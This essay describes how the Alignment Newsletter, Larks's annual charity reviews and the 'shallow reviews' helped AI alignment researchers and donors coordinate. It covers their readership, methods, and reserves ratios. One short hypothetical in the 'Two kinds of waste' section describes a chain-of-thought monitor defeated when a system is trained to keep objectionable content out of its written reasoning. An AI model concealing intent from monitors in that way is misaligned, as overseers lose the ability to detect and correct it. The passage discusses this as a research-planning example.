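# Literature reviews, newsletters and agenda maps as coordination tools in AI alignment

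## What problem were these tools meant to solve?

AI alignment research studies how to make sure that artificial intelligence benefits people. Since 2016, a few people in or near the field have written regular overviews of it so that researchers and donors could find out who was working on what. Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter (2018 to 2022) as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. With some help from co-writers, he used it to summarise new work for technical researchers. The pseudonymous writer Larks compared research organisations for donors in annual reviews from 2016 to 2021. The "shallow reviews" (from 2023) are long lists of current lines of research for anyone trying to get oriented in the field. These coordination tools let people choose their work or their giving based on what others are doing, without a central planner.

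According to *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), "alignment" originally referred to the problem of pointing an AI in a direction, but people now use the word for the whole field around that problem. The field includes attempts to infer human values from human choices, work on unintended goals that a system may acquire in training, and studies of how institutions should govern the technology.

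In the survey talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah gave the usual case for alignment work by comparing humanity's position with that of gorillas. AI systems smarter than people could become the dominant force on the planet, as people have, and that could go badly for people. This alone does not imply catastrophe, but Shah argued that people should have a sound technical reason to expect powerful AI systems to be beneficial, and that they currently have none. Shah's impression was that virtually everyone in the field accepts this much, though they disagree about many of the more specific questions.

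### A small field

The Alignment Newsletter first went out on 9 April 2018 and had 889 subscribers a year later. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, guessed that even if most technical safety researchers and most strategy and policy researchers had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the total.

The field has since grown several times over. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, the number of full-time workers that a group's effort adds up to) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. These are also guesses, though more systematic ones. McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and output, and estimated its staff by intuition. The method misses people who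 work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had always been revised upwards, and inferred that the true current technical figure might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. Part of the upward revision occurs because the newer model counts each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding.

These tools were meant to help researchers keep track of one another's work. In a field of 150 people, if three spend a year repeating what another team has done, the field loses 2% of its yearly effort. The amount of writing also grew quickly. Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 articles a year on the field's two main outlets in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022. Most authors had written fewer than five, and a few had written more than 60.

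### Scattered work and unsettled words

Those two outlets were arXiv, the server where scientists post preprints, and the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. There were many others. When Kirchner and colleagues set out to gather the field's literature in 2022, they collected it from eight kinds of source:

| Channel | Items collected |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
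| arXiv preprints | 707 |
| Entries in public wikis | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Full-length reports outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

Preprints, where a machine learning researcher would expect to find new results, make up about 12% of the items. The count exaggerates the imbalance, because a forum post is often much less substantial than a paper. But theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so someone who read only one of them would miss much of a whole type of research. The forum was a partial hub, because authors often cross-posted or announced there what they had published elsewhere.

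Even the people who read most had trouble finding relevant work. By 2019 Shah was drawing on other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sifting preprints. Twitter was getting worse as a source and Arxiv Sanity was mostly no longer useful for this, so Shah asked readers for suggestions.

Some of the discussion was private. Wei Dai (2019), in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, reported that draft articles on AI safety, shared by invitation, often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of those comments left no trace in the finished article, and some drafts stayed unpublished, so no overview built from public sources can cover this material. People who replied to Dai gave sensible reasons for working this way. Authors can pick the best critics and make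 embarrassing mistakes in private, and commenters who work for an organisation can share a passing thought without going on the record. One respondent defended the arrangement as a good division of labour, with small groups refining early drafts and the public seeing polished work. But it disadvantages people outside those groups. Dai had got into a couple of important drafts only by finding out about them accidentally and asking for an invitation.

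In many sciences a few journals or conferences do some of this sorting, but alignment had no such venue. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety with the neighbouring field of AI ethics. For ethics they could use the complete proceedings of two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they had to extend an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. In early 2026 the founders of a new Alignment Journal reviewed the existing options (traditional journals, machine learning conferences, workshops and online forums) and concluded that none had a strong claim to be the field's standard venue. Later that year the journal named its first editorial board and began inviting selected papers, with open submissions planned for October.

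Inconsistent vocabulary made searching harder. In the survey talk, Shah introduced "the specification problem", the difficulty of stating exactly what one wants a system to do, and added that others call it "outer alignment". One formal approach to it is called both "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" and "assistance games". A search for one name can miss papers that use the other. The word "alignment" is also used for several different things. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, called it a broad and often contested label, and a reader objected that the journal's planned scope was closer to "theoretical AI safety".

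Researchers also did not agree on what the subfields were. Kirchner and colleagues tried to derive them from the texts, using software to group articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. They got five clusters, but conceded that the choice of five was partly subjective and that two articles in the same cluster need not share a method or a research agenda.

### What nobody could look up

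The first shallow review, in 2023, described this problem in its opening lines. It said that the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, what people had abandoned and why, what had only been renamed, and how one piece of work related to another. It also said that most existing maps were too old to guide anyone. It argued for making a new one because you cannot improve an allocation of resources if you do not know what the current allocation is.

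That is the judgement of well-placed people, who offered no measurements to support it. Their point about abandoned work is perhaps the least obvious. Researchers whose project fails often move on without writing a paper, so the next person to have the idea finds no warning. The Alignment Journal's founders seem to have had this gap in mind when they asked for negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, where the author can state why the attempt failed.

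Donors needed to compare organisations, but Larks (2016), in *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, pointed out that people had evaluated them individually and nobody seemed to have compared them. A donor who reads a favourable report on one institute still cannot tell whether another would do more with the same money. Larks took GiveWell, which compares global health charities, as a model. Newcomers lacked a list of the options. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in its series, is partly meant to help new researchers get their bearings and learn the standing criticisms of each approach.

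### Two kinds of waste

The shallow reviews sort the field by agenda, meaning a line of research with a stated aim and an explanation of how achieving it would make AI safer. Teams can share an agenda or pursue several at once. People who don't know about each other's agendas can waste effort.

Duplicated work, where two groups do substantially the same research without knowing it, is the simpler of the two problems. Suppose a team in Berkeley spends six months building a test of whether chatbots flatter their users, while a team in Prague spends the same six months on a nearly identical test, which it calls a measure of "approval-seeking". Each team learns of the other's work when the preprints come out.

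Cross-purpose work is made up of projects that undercut each other or can't be combined, because they rest on conflicting assumptions or use the same words differently. Suppose one team builds a monitor that reads an AI system's written reasoning and raises an alarm at signs of bad intent. The monitor works only if the written reasoning is an accurate record of the system's thinking. If a second team trains the system to keep objectionable content out of its reasoning, both projects can succeed by their own measures, but a company that adopts both may end up with a monitor that never raises an alarm.

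It can be useful for researchers to work from conflicting assumptions. As Shah said in the talk, many agendas make sense only in some possible futures. For instance, researchers disagreed about whether advanced AI will be a single agent that does everything or many separate services that each do one task. While nobody knows the answer, it is reasonable for some people to prepare for each case, even though at least one group's work will probably matter less. People waste effort when they bet on one future without realizing it, or when they try to combine results that depend on opposite bets.

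Some duplication is also useful. The clearest example is replication, in which a second team deliberately repeats an experiment to find out whether the result holds. It doesn't count as duplicated work here, because the second team knows about the first. Opinions vary on how valuable replication is in this field. When a reader asked whether the Alignment Journal would accept replications of empirical work, the person who replied said not yet, because the founders wanted to start with a narrow scope and replication seemed less important in machine learning than in the physical sciences. The same person granted that there was a strong argument for replication in general.

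Separate attempts at one problem can also guard against the failure of any one of them. Larks's review of 2016 papers included three from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, on how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The third, *Logical Induction*, greatly impressed Larks, and MIRI thought it superseded at least one of the others. The earlier attempt looks redundant in hindsight, but nobody could have known beforehand which approach would work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that keeping the AI safety and AI ethics research communities apart lets each follow its own line of inquiry without a forced synthesis. They add that separation can also lead one community to "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing or learning from it. A coordination tool should therefore reduce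 the overlap that nobody chose, rather than all overlap.

### How an overview could help

For an overview to reduce either kind of waste, four things have to happen in order:

1. The people whose plans are at stake read it.
2. They notice an overlap or a conflict with what they intend to do.
3. They change their plans: they drop a project, divide it with the other team, join forces, or give their money elsewhere.
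4. Less effort goes to waste as a result.

Because each step depends on the one before, the losses multiply. To use invented figures, if half of the teams heading for an unwitting overlap read the overview, a third of those spot the overlap, a third of those act on it, and the action saves effort half of the time, then the tool prevents about one case of waste in 36. That could still be worthwhile if the tool takes one person a few hundred hours a year and the project it prevents would have taken a team twelve months. But a large readership is, by itself, weak evidence of how much waste a tool prevents.

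The steps also differ in how easy they are to observe. Counting subscribers is simple. Noticing happens in a reader's head, and it can fail for the reasons already given, since the Berkeley team could read a one-line summary of "approval-seeking" and not recognise its own project. A change of plan leaves some trace, but people change plans for many reasons, and a team that has already hired staff or promised results to a funder may carry on regardless. The last step requires judging what would have happened without the tool. In a field of a few hundred people, the two teams might well have heard about each other from a mutual acquaintance within the month, in which case the overview saved them a few weeks at most. A change of plan can even do harm, because if both teams read the same issue and each leaves the project to the other, nobody builds the test.

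## How did the Alignment Newsletter work, and who read it?

The Alignment Newsletter began as an internal email at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group where Shah was working on his doctorate. At a CHAI seminar, someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah was already collecting papers and summarising them in his notes, so he offered to do it all himself. To save his colleagues more time, he added a quick summary of each paper and said who would benefit from reading it.

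He sent five issues within CHAI over a little under two months before opening the newsletter to the public. By the fourth, he had realised that he could not summarise every link he found, so he began to send some without summaries. He also sorted the items into more categories. As he explained in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he kept the trial private because he thought people had a limited willingness to try new things, and he did not want to use it up on an unfinished product. He reasoned that if two or more earlier alignment newsletters had failed, people would have expected his to fail too and would not have subscribed. For the same reason, he committed to at least six months of issues, as long as other people found them valuable. He later admitted that he could not point to any good outcome of that commitment.

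The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. He then announced the newsletter, and it had 141 subscribers by the second issue.

### How Shah put an issue together

Shah looked for new material in other newsletters, blogs and websites. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he estimated that he could decide in about five minutes whether to include something. Reading it and writing it up took much longer, and a whole issue took him about 15 hours.

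He and his co-writers covered only public documents, so the newsletter could help people avoid repeating finished work but was much less help with work in progress. Two months into building its test for flattery in chatbots, the imaginary Berkeley team has published nothing, and a team in Prague could read every issue without learning of the project.

The next step was to enter the item in a spreadsheet. Shah had built the spreadsheet before the first public issue as a database of his own reading, to replace a Google Doc. It held each item's category, plus a summary and an opinion if someone had written them.

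Shah kept the summary and the opinion separate. He said in 2021 that a summary contains what the authors would agree with, and an opinion contains what he himself believes. If he thought a claim was wrong, he usually left it out of the summary. If the claim was central, he kept it and typically stated his disagreement in the opinion. He often let the authors comment before publication, and they were usually happy apart from a few specific points. This practice kept the summaries short and fair, but readers could not tell from them which minor claims Shah had dropped as mistaken.

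Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's most important feature. People write papers about ideas they think are important, and in his view many papers aim more at looking impressive than at conveying facts. A researcher who did not do the work can give a more detached view of how much it matters. For the same reason, he worried about entries on his own posts, for which he had no outside view to offer. He had not planned the opinions in advance, but arrived at them and at detailed summaries over a couple of months. He wished he had studied established newsletters such as Import AI before he started, because he might then have seen the value of both right away.

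Finally, a script that Shah wrote turned the spreadsheet into an email. It stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if the summariser's name was not on the list of writers. It also produced two versions of each issue, and only the version for CHAI included strong criticisms. Shah later added a tag that automatically found and linked any earlier entry he referred to, which he had previously done by hand. He valued being able to adapt the script more than the time it saved. When the researcher Richard Ngo joined as a writer in September 2018, Shah only had to add a "Summarizer" column and change a few lines of code.

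The text then went out by email and appeared on the Alignment Forum, on Twitter and on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many of its posts with the Alignment Forum. Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin. Robert Miles read them aloud for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. The podcast's last episode covers issue 173, from July 2022, near the end of the newsletter's run.

### What an entry added to a paper

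In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue with each other while a human judges who is right. Their abstract starts from the problem that AI systems need to learn complex human goals and preferences to be useful for difficult real-world tasks. OpenAI, where they worked, also released a simple debate game on a website.

Less than two weeks later, Shah (2018) included a response to the paper among the week's highlights in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*. A forum user called Vaniver had played several rounds of the game and written about them. Shah wrote in a two-sentence summary that Vaniver had become more optimistic about debate, but still worried that it succeeded only because the examples were toy ones. Someone who had read only the paper's abstract would learn that an outsider had made a first trial of the game, and had a specific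 doubt about whether the result would carry over to serious questions.

In the opinion section, Shah wrote that he had not played the game. He had at first found it hard to see how a debate picks out one path through a tree of possible arguments, and he thought that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped. This pointed readers with the same difficulty to Vaniver's examples. Below the opinion, Shah listed the original paper as a prerequisite.

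The entry was too short to replace Vaniver's post, and Shah did not intend it to. At that time he was mostly helping people decide what to read. He did this more directly in another early entry, on Matthew Rahtz's account of trying to reproduce a paper on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Shah told people who did such research regularly that they would probably not get much out of the account, and told everyone else to read it.

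### The spreadsheet and its changelog

A year in, Shah asked readers to stop thinking of him as the person who summarised papers every week. They should think of him as the person who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers, and who also happened to send out its changelog (the list of what has been added or altered since the last version). The email was one way of using the spreadsheet. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* he recommended three others:

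- To review the literature on a topic, find the relevant categories and use the summaries to choose which papers to read in full.
- On coming across an interesting new paper, search for its title and read the summary and opinion before deciding whether to read the paper itself.
- On coming across an interesting idea, search for related words to find other writing about it.

He thought most of his summaries were more useful than an abstract for the second purpose, and that the longer ones could be more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion together. The third purpose applied mainly to ideas from outside academia, since Google Scholar already worked well for academic ones.

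Searching the spreadsheet seems more promising than reading the weekly email for avoiding duplicated work. An email arrives when a paper is new, but its reader may not care about the topic until a year later. A researcher planning a project can search the spreadsheet while the results could still change the plan. Shah's statistics cover only the email, so they do not show how many people searched the spreadsheet this way.

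The field's inconsistent vocabulary also made these searches harder. The categories could help, but only for people who knew which one to open. Shah used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of something he had read long before. He expected it to be much more useful to him than to others, because the categories made intuitive sense to him and he had read far more than the typical researcher.

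The newsletter was also incomplete. Shah said in 2019 that it had no content from before 2018 and often lacked good work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and decide, because he found that work hard to understand. For example, an April 2018 issue lists three posts under "Agent foundations" by title and author only, while most entries under "Iterated distillation and amplification", another theoretical heading, have both a summary and an opinion. Since MIRI, one of the field's best-known organisations, was the main organisation working on agent foundations, a researcher who relied on the newsletter would have had a less complete picture of it.

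One reader saw significant value in an open, exhaustive database of the field's research, but was unsure whether Shah was the best person to keep it and wondered whether an AI company's safety team already had one in-house. Shah was 95% confident that none did. He agreed that such a database would be valuable, and he intended to keep adding links even when he could not write the summaries. But he suspected that a full-time researcher like himself would do more good by doing more research than by summarising everything. He suggested that people who wanted a broader view take the most interesting papers from the annual literature review and look up their summaries in the spreadsheet. The review might include an agent foundations paper that he had never covered.

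### More writers

Ngo wrote on a variety of topics, and Dan Hendrycks, who joined soon after, covered robustness and uncertainty. Even with their help, Shah soon fell behind. By August 2019 he was sending an issue only every other week, and in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019) he reported a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably want to send out. He looked for a publisher to assemble, proofread and send each issue, and for writers likely to produce at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month. Applicants had to submit a sample summary and opinion.

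The backlog was one reason for this. Another was that Shah thought he was getting worse at representing other people's views. As he learned more, he had developed what he called "my own idiosyncratic beliefs", and he found it harder to read a post from its author's perspective. He said he would now do worse at an Ideological Turing Test, which tests whether someone can state an opposing view well enough to pass as one of its supporters. He hoped more writers would bring more diverse opinions.

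The call worked, and in September 2019 CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that there were eight active summarisers, that everyone who helped could choose to be paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Weekly issues resumed, and Shah found the newcomers easier to train than he had expected. But most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries and then effectively stopped. By April 2021, more than half of the nine people who could in theory contribute no longer wrote summaries, the rest did so only occasionally, and Shah was again writing most of the newsletter. He chose not to recruit again because by then he wanted to make a different kind of newsletter, based on his own views.

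### Who subscribed

Shah reported the email figures on the newsletter's first and third anniversaries. The number of people who clicked on a link is a calculation from his percentages:

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened a typical issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
| People who opened it | about 450 | about 950 |
| Share who clicked on a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
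| People who clicked on a link | about 90–130 | about 100 |

Subscriptions nearly tripled and the number of opened emails doubled, but the number of people who clicked through to a source stayed roughly the same. Shah was not too worried, because the summaries had become fuller, so readers needed the originals less, and each issue covered fewer items, so readers had fewer chances to find one that interested them. He also supposed that some long-standing subscribers had lost interest and now filtered the email, or opened it and immediately closed it. These explanations have opposite implications for how much people learned, and the rates alone are not enough to tell them apart. The rates also exclude everyone who read the newsletter on a website.

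Some of the early growth came from other people's recommendations. The largest jump after the launch weeks was 112 new subscribers in one week of July 2018, when the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tweeted a list of favourite newsletters. Shah did no publicity beyond the first announcement, since he wrote for people who already knew the basic arguments and doubted that others would get much from the newsletter. It still grew to over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Alignment Newsletter*.

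Even in 2019 the list was several times larger than the field, and Shah did not know who most of these people were. He picked 25 subscribers at random and tried to look them up. He had met eight and heard of two more. "X-risk" in his categories is short for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future:

| Category | Subscribers in the sample |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in x-risk | 6 |
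| Could not easily be found | 5 |
| Members of the x-risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and x-risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to x-risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

Six of the 25 sampled subscribers were sympathetic AI researchers or members of the x-risk community, the groups closest to the intended audience. The same share of all 889 subscribers would be about 210 people, close to Shah's guess that the field could account for at most 100 to 200. But because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80 people to about 400, and some members of the x-risk community did other kinds of work.

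The share of the field that subscribed is harder to estimate. Shah once wrote that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter. He knew many of these people, so his impression had some basis, but his sample can't confirm it because he drew it from subscribers. To measure coverage, he would have needed to survey a list of alignment researchers. Coverage matters for coordination because two teams are more likely to discover that their work overlaps if both read the same overview, and hundreds of extra readers outside the field don't make up for a team that doesn't read it.

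Shah was surprised that so many outsiders found the newsletter worthwhile. He suggested that some were interested in AI safety without working on it full time, and that others studied fairness or explanations in present-day AI, which he occasionally covered. Among the less flattering possibilities he raised was that people enjoyed feeling part of an elite that understood the jargon. A second-year college student conceded with a laugh that this might be true of them, but said they looked up what they didn't understand and were building a useful knowledge base. Another commenter tried to explain the size of the readership with a rough estimate. It assumed that about 10,000 people belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, that 16% of them consider AI risk a top priority, and that about half of those are considering a career in it. This gives a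 figure near 1,000. Shah found this roughly plausible, although from his own experience he would have guessed that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field.

### From notices to explanations

By 2021 Shah distinguished two types of summary. Advertisements, as he called them, state a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to read it. Explanations also convey the key insight behind the results, so that readers do not have to read the paper. He had moved towards explanations, which took more space because he had to define jargon and give examples.

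For example, an entry from that spring covered a paper about robot learning by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues. Shah asks the reader to imagine a robot that walks past a person on the right, and a trainer who wants it to pass on the left but can only nudge its path a little at a time. The nudging fails because one of the paths in between runs straight into the person. According to the paper, the same thing can happen when researchers take a system trained on one task and train it further on another, since the usual training method also works by small adjustments. The paper's remedy is to remove the penalty for collisions in a simulation, let the system switch from one side to the other, and then gradually restore the penalty.

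In the opinion, Shah questions how far this extends, because a large neural network might consider both routes and then choose one, and a small adjustment could then switch its choice from right to left with no collision in between. Unlike the 2018 entry on debate, this entry gives someone who reads nothing else the mechanism, the remedy and a possible objection in a few paragraphs.

Sometimes Shah gave a whole issue to a single subject, such as a long report that used comparisons with biological brains to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In the index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), the first 53 titles have only a number and in some cases a date, while nearly every title from issue 54 on names a topic. Readers were less keen on these long issues than Shah had assumed. In a 2021 survey with 66 responses, they gave the single-topic issues the lowest average rating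 of any component, 3.88 out of 5, against 4.27 for regular summaries.

As entries grew longer, the newsletter included fewer of them, although the field was publishing more. Shah could accept this because he had become surer of what alignment researchers needed to know. In 2018 his views had been changing wildly every couple of months. Soon after the first anniversary they settled into a fairly firm framework, and he began to choose articles partly by how well they fitted it. At first he had tried to cover most high-quality work in a few subfields, above all reward learning, where a system infers what people want. Later he became interested in many more subfields than he could follow, so he relied on quick judgements of how exciting a paper was likely to be. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment, but often left out work that was merely relevant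 to it.

An article also had to present something new, with decent evidence that it was true or useful. He usually would not include a replication, though he could imagine doing so if he had doubted the original result. So readers could not rely on the newsletter to learn whether a finding had held up.

Even as he became more selective, he gave some of his most thorough coverage to agent foundations, which he had often skipped in the first year. This included a 2020 issue on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

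In 2021 Shah told readers that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field as it had been, though he still thought it pretty good for that purpose. He said other researchers would probably choose quite a different set of articles, especially academic ones. He advised busy people to read only the highlights, or to keep the spreadsheet open and search it whenever a paper caught their eye.

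He also asked readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. His selection depended on his own view of alignment, and even someone who fully shared that view should not rely on it, because he often misjudged how important a paper was. When a paper left him unimpressed, his opinion of it almost always rose after he talked to its authors. He also chose the highlights by whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading an article, which is a different question from an evaluator's. A paper full of practical tricks for training systems on human feedback could do a great deal of good and still not be highlighted, because many of those researchers did not work with such systems, so a donor would have been wrong to take its absence as a sign of poor work.

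## How did the annual reviews compare research with budgets?

At the end of each year from 2016 to 2021, Larks wrote a review judging the work of AI safety organisations. Shah asked readers not to use his newsletter for this purpose. For each review, Larks read what the organisations had published over the previous twelve months, compared it with what they had spent, and decided where to give his own money. He wrote for donors who had no contacts inside these organisations. By 2021 he hoped that someone who had ignored the field all year could read the review and its links, then choose where to donate about as well as anyone could without interviewing the researchers.

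Larks compared his role to GiveWell's and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies so that investors can decide which shares to buy. He admitted in the first review that he lacked a measure like theirs. GiveWell can estimate how many years of life a health charity adds for a given sum, and an analyst can look at profits. Nobody can measure how much a paper on decision theory lowers the risk of a catastrophe, so Larks had to judge the value of each organisation's research himself.

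Comparing a year's output with a year's budget also gives only an average, whereas a donor wants to know what an additional dollar would achieve. Larks started from the average and then looked for reasons why further money might achieve more or less. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had tried a more direct approach when it assessed MIRI in 2016. It asked to focus on papers by recent recruits, because new donations would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake, because productive new recruits can hide a fall in output among an institute's founders. He took the argument from finance, where a company can buy growth in small new businesses to cover up a weakness in its main one.

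### Reading a year's papers

Larks counted papers from December of one year through November of the next. The first paper from Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, missed that year's cut-off by one day. Larks held it over for a 2022 review, which never appeared.

Researchers from several organisations often wrote a paper together, so Larks needed a rule for assigning credit. He credited each paper to the organisation of its first author, who in most academic fields has done most of the work. If an author belonged to both a university and a safety organisation, the safety organisation got the credit. Larks acknowledged the objection that working with outsiders may be good for the field because it draws more people in. Under this rule, an institute whose researchers often help on other people's papers will look less productive than it is.

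Larks usually gave each paper a paragraph with a summary, a short judgement and, in the later reviews, a topic tag. In 2021, for example, he reviewed a paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda about a system that learns by imitating a teacher. The system keeps several plausible models of how the teacher behaves. It gives each action only the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and it asks the teacher for help when the models disagree a lot. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that this keeps the probability of a catastrophe low, provided that the true model of the teacher was among the plausible ones at the start. Larks doubted that one could count on this condition, but called the paper excellent. He credited it to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University group that studied threats to humanity's survival, and noted that researchers from DeepMind,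 Google's AI laboratory, were also among the authors.

Larks's one complaint was that the paper never used the term "mesa-optimisers", which refers to systems that acquire goals of their own in training. A forum post about the paper made clear that this was its subject. The word was left out perhaps because of the paper's reviewers, but Larks found the paper's significance much harder to see without it, and anyone searching for the usual term would have missed the paper.

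Larks also asked how replaceable each paper was, meaning how likely it was that researchers with no special concern for safety would have written it anyway. This counted strongly in MIRI's favor, because he believed almost nobody else would do its work on agent foundations, whereas companies might solve some other safety problems while building self-driving cars.

The review was divided by organisation, because donors give to organisations. Readers who wanted a topic had to search for its tag. The 2021 review had 21 tags, including both "NearTerm" and "ShortTerm". Larks admitted that he had not chosen them scientifically and advised readers to try more than one.

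Larks also emailed the organisations a few simple questions about things like money and staff, and found them far more willing to mention people who had joined than people who had left. Before publication he sent many, but not all, of the organisations a draft of the section about them. In 2021 at least 22 of the 31 received one. They could correct mistakes, but this was not a technical review of the research. Larks did not generally check the proofs in the papers, though he said so when he could not follow the mathematics, and he trusted researchers to have reported their simulations honestly.

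The coverage was uneven. CHAI's academics published a great deal, and he read only the papers that interested him most. He pointed out that a small organisation that produced a single report would have had all its work covered. He also mostly did not mention weak papers. A reader therefore could not compare organisations by dividing the number of entries for each organisation by its budget.

### How long could a charity last without new money?

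From 2018, Larks also compared each organisation's reserves with its plans. In the later reviews, he divided its cash and pledged grants by its budget for the coming year. This reserves ratio is the number of years the organisation could carry out its plans without raising more money. He used it to measure urgency, because if two groups are equally good, the one that will run out of money sooner has more need of a donation now.

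In 2021, for example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university research groups with things like hiring engineers, had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2.0 million in 2022. Its ratio was therefore 2.4 ÷ 2.0, or 1.2 years. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had $6.6 million and planned to spend $3.6 million, which comes to 1.8 years. The table compares them with four other organisations from the same review:

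| Organisation | Cash and pledges | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Reserves ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $240,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 years |
| BERI | $2.4 million | $2.3 million | $2.0 million | 1.2 years |
| AI Safety Camp | $236,000 | $29,665 | $153,400 | 1.5 years |
| 80,000 Hours | $6.6 million | $3.0 million | $3.6 million | 1.8 years |
| MIRI | $30 million | about $7.5 million | $6 million | about 5 years |
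| CHAI | $11 million | $1.25 million | $1.75 million | about 6 years |

Larks called these figures only suggestive, and the table shows one reason why: the ratio depends on planned spending, which organisations set themselves. AI Safety Camp, which trains newcomers to do research, planned to spend about five times as much in 2022 as it had in 2021. At its 2021 rate, its money would have lasted about eight years. AI Impacts, a small group best known for studying when advanced AI might arrive, had enough money for well over a year at its old rate of spending, and its need looked urgent mainly because it hoped to hire.

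Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, held about $5.5 million but reported only 16 months of reserves because it could not use restricted funds for its running costs. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford said that such figures meant little for it because the university required it to have several years of salary in hand for each employee. FHI could not share its finances in 2021 because the university had temporarily banned it from fundraising. In 2018, Larks used a different formula, which first subtracted committed annual funding from the next year's budget, so his ratios are not always comparable across years.

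Larks accepted that charities have more reason to hold reserves than companies that sell products, because their income depends on the whims of donors. But he thought donors should prefer smaller reserves, because the money could be funding research elsewhere and an organisation that does not need to persuade anyone to fund it can drift away from its purpose. In the later reviews he gave little weight to requests for much more than 18 months of reserves. He reasoned that a charity that starts its December fundraising with a year's reserves will end it with those reserves plus whatever it has raised.

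In 2018, when his limit was a year, Larks applied this argument to a cautious charity whose donors will not build up its reserves. The charity may cut its activities to make its money last. Donors then see a smaller budget and decide that it needs even less. Eventually it has no budget, and the money goes to groups that spend it promptly. Larks considered this a good outcome because donations would fund research sooner. That seems right for a project that can stop and restart, but less convincing for a group that has to offer researchers multi-year jobs.

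### What published papers could not show

Larks worked mainly from public documents, whereas most evaluators of small research groups rely heavily on talking to people. He did so because inside information tends to favour people the evaluator already knows, and because readers can check a published paper but not a private conversation. He had a background in institutional investment and thought that many funders put too much faith in finding one brilliant person who "gets it". He worried that this rewards people who talk well or know the right donors. To guard against that, he looked at past output, which he thought even people with inside knowledge should use more.

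He also preferred to judge organisations rather than individual researchers, because this kept institutions accountable and an ordinary donor would find it hard to fund one researcher directly. But it meant he missed anything that never became public, including the discussions in private Google Docs that Wei Dai had described.

New groups did badly under this method. In 2016 Larks criticised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge for having put no research online over several years. A year later the centre's first employee replied that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015, about a year before the criticism, and that papers take longer than that to get through peer review. Larks accepted that his approach favoured mature organisations but defended it as the right one for outsiders. He argued that people who know the founders should fund a new group's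 early years, as they do with start-up companies, and that outside donors can take over once the group has a record to examine. But a group whose founders know nobody rich may never get that far. The CSER employee made a similar point about the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a very small organisation that, in his view, had never had enough money to show what it could do.

Secret research was harder to assess. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody made an explicit decision to release them. Larks understood the policy because some findings might help people build dangerous systems, and he did not want researchers to publish those just to attract funding. But a donor cannot tell valuable secret work from no work at all. He considered whether large donors could read the research and vouch for it to everyone else, but noted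 that MIRI had not disclosed any such arrangement.

Two years later Larks still thought well of MIRI's staff and of the little they released, but he could not endorse funding a large organisation that had gone years without showing tangible results. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programmes it had launched in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Larks had given MIRI little credit for them, so the news hardly changed his opinion. Refusing to fund work that donors could not see turned out well in this case, but donors following the same rule would also have passed over the programmes if they had been succeeding.

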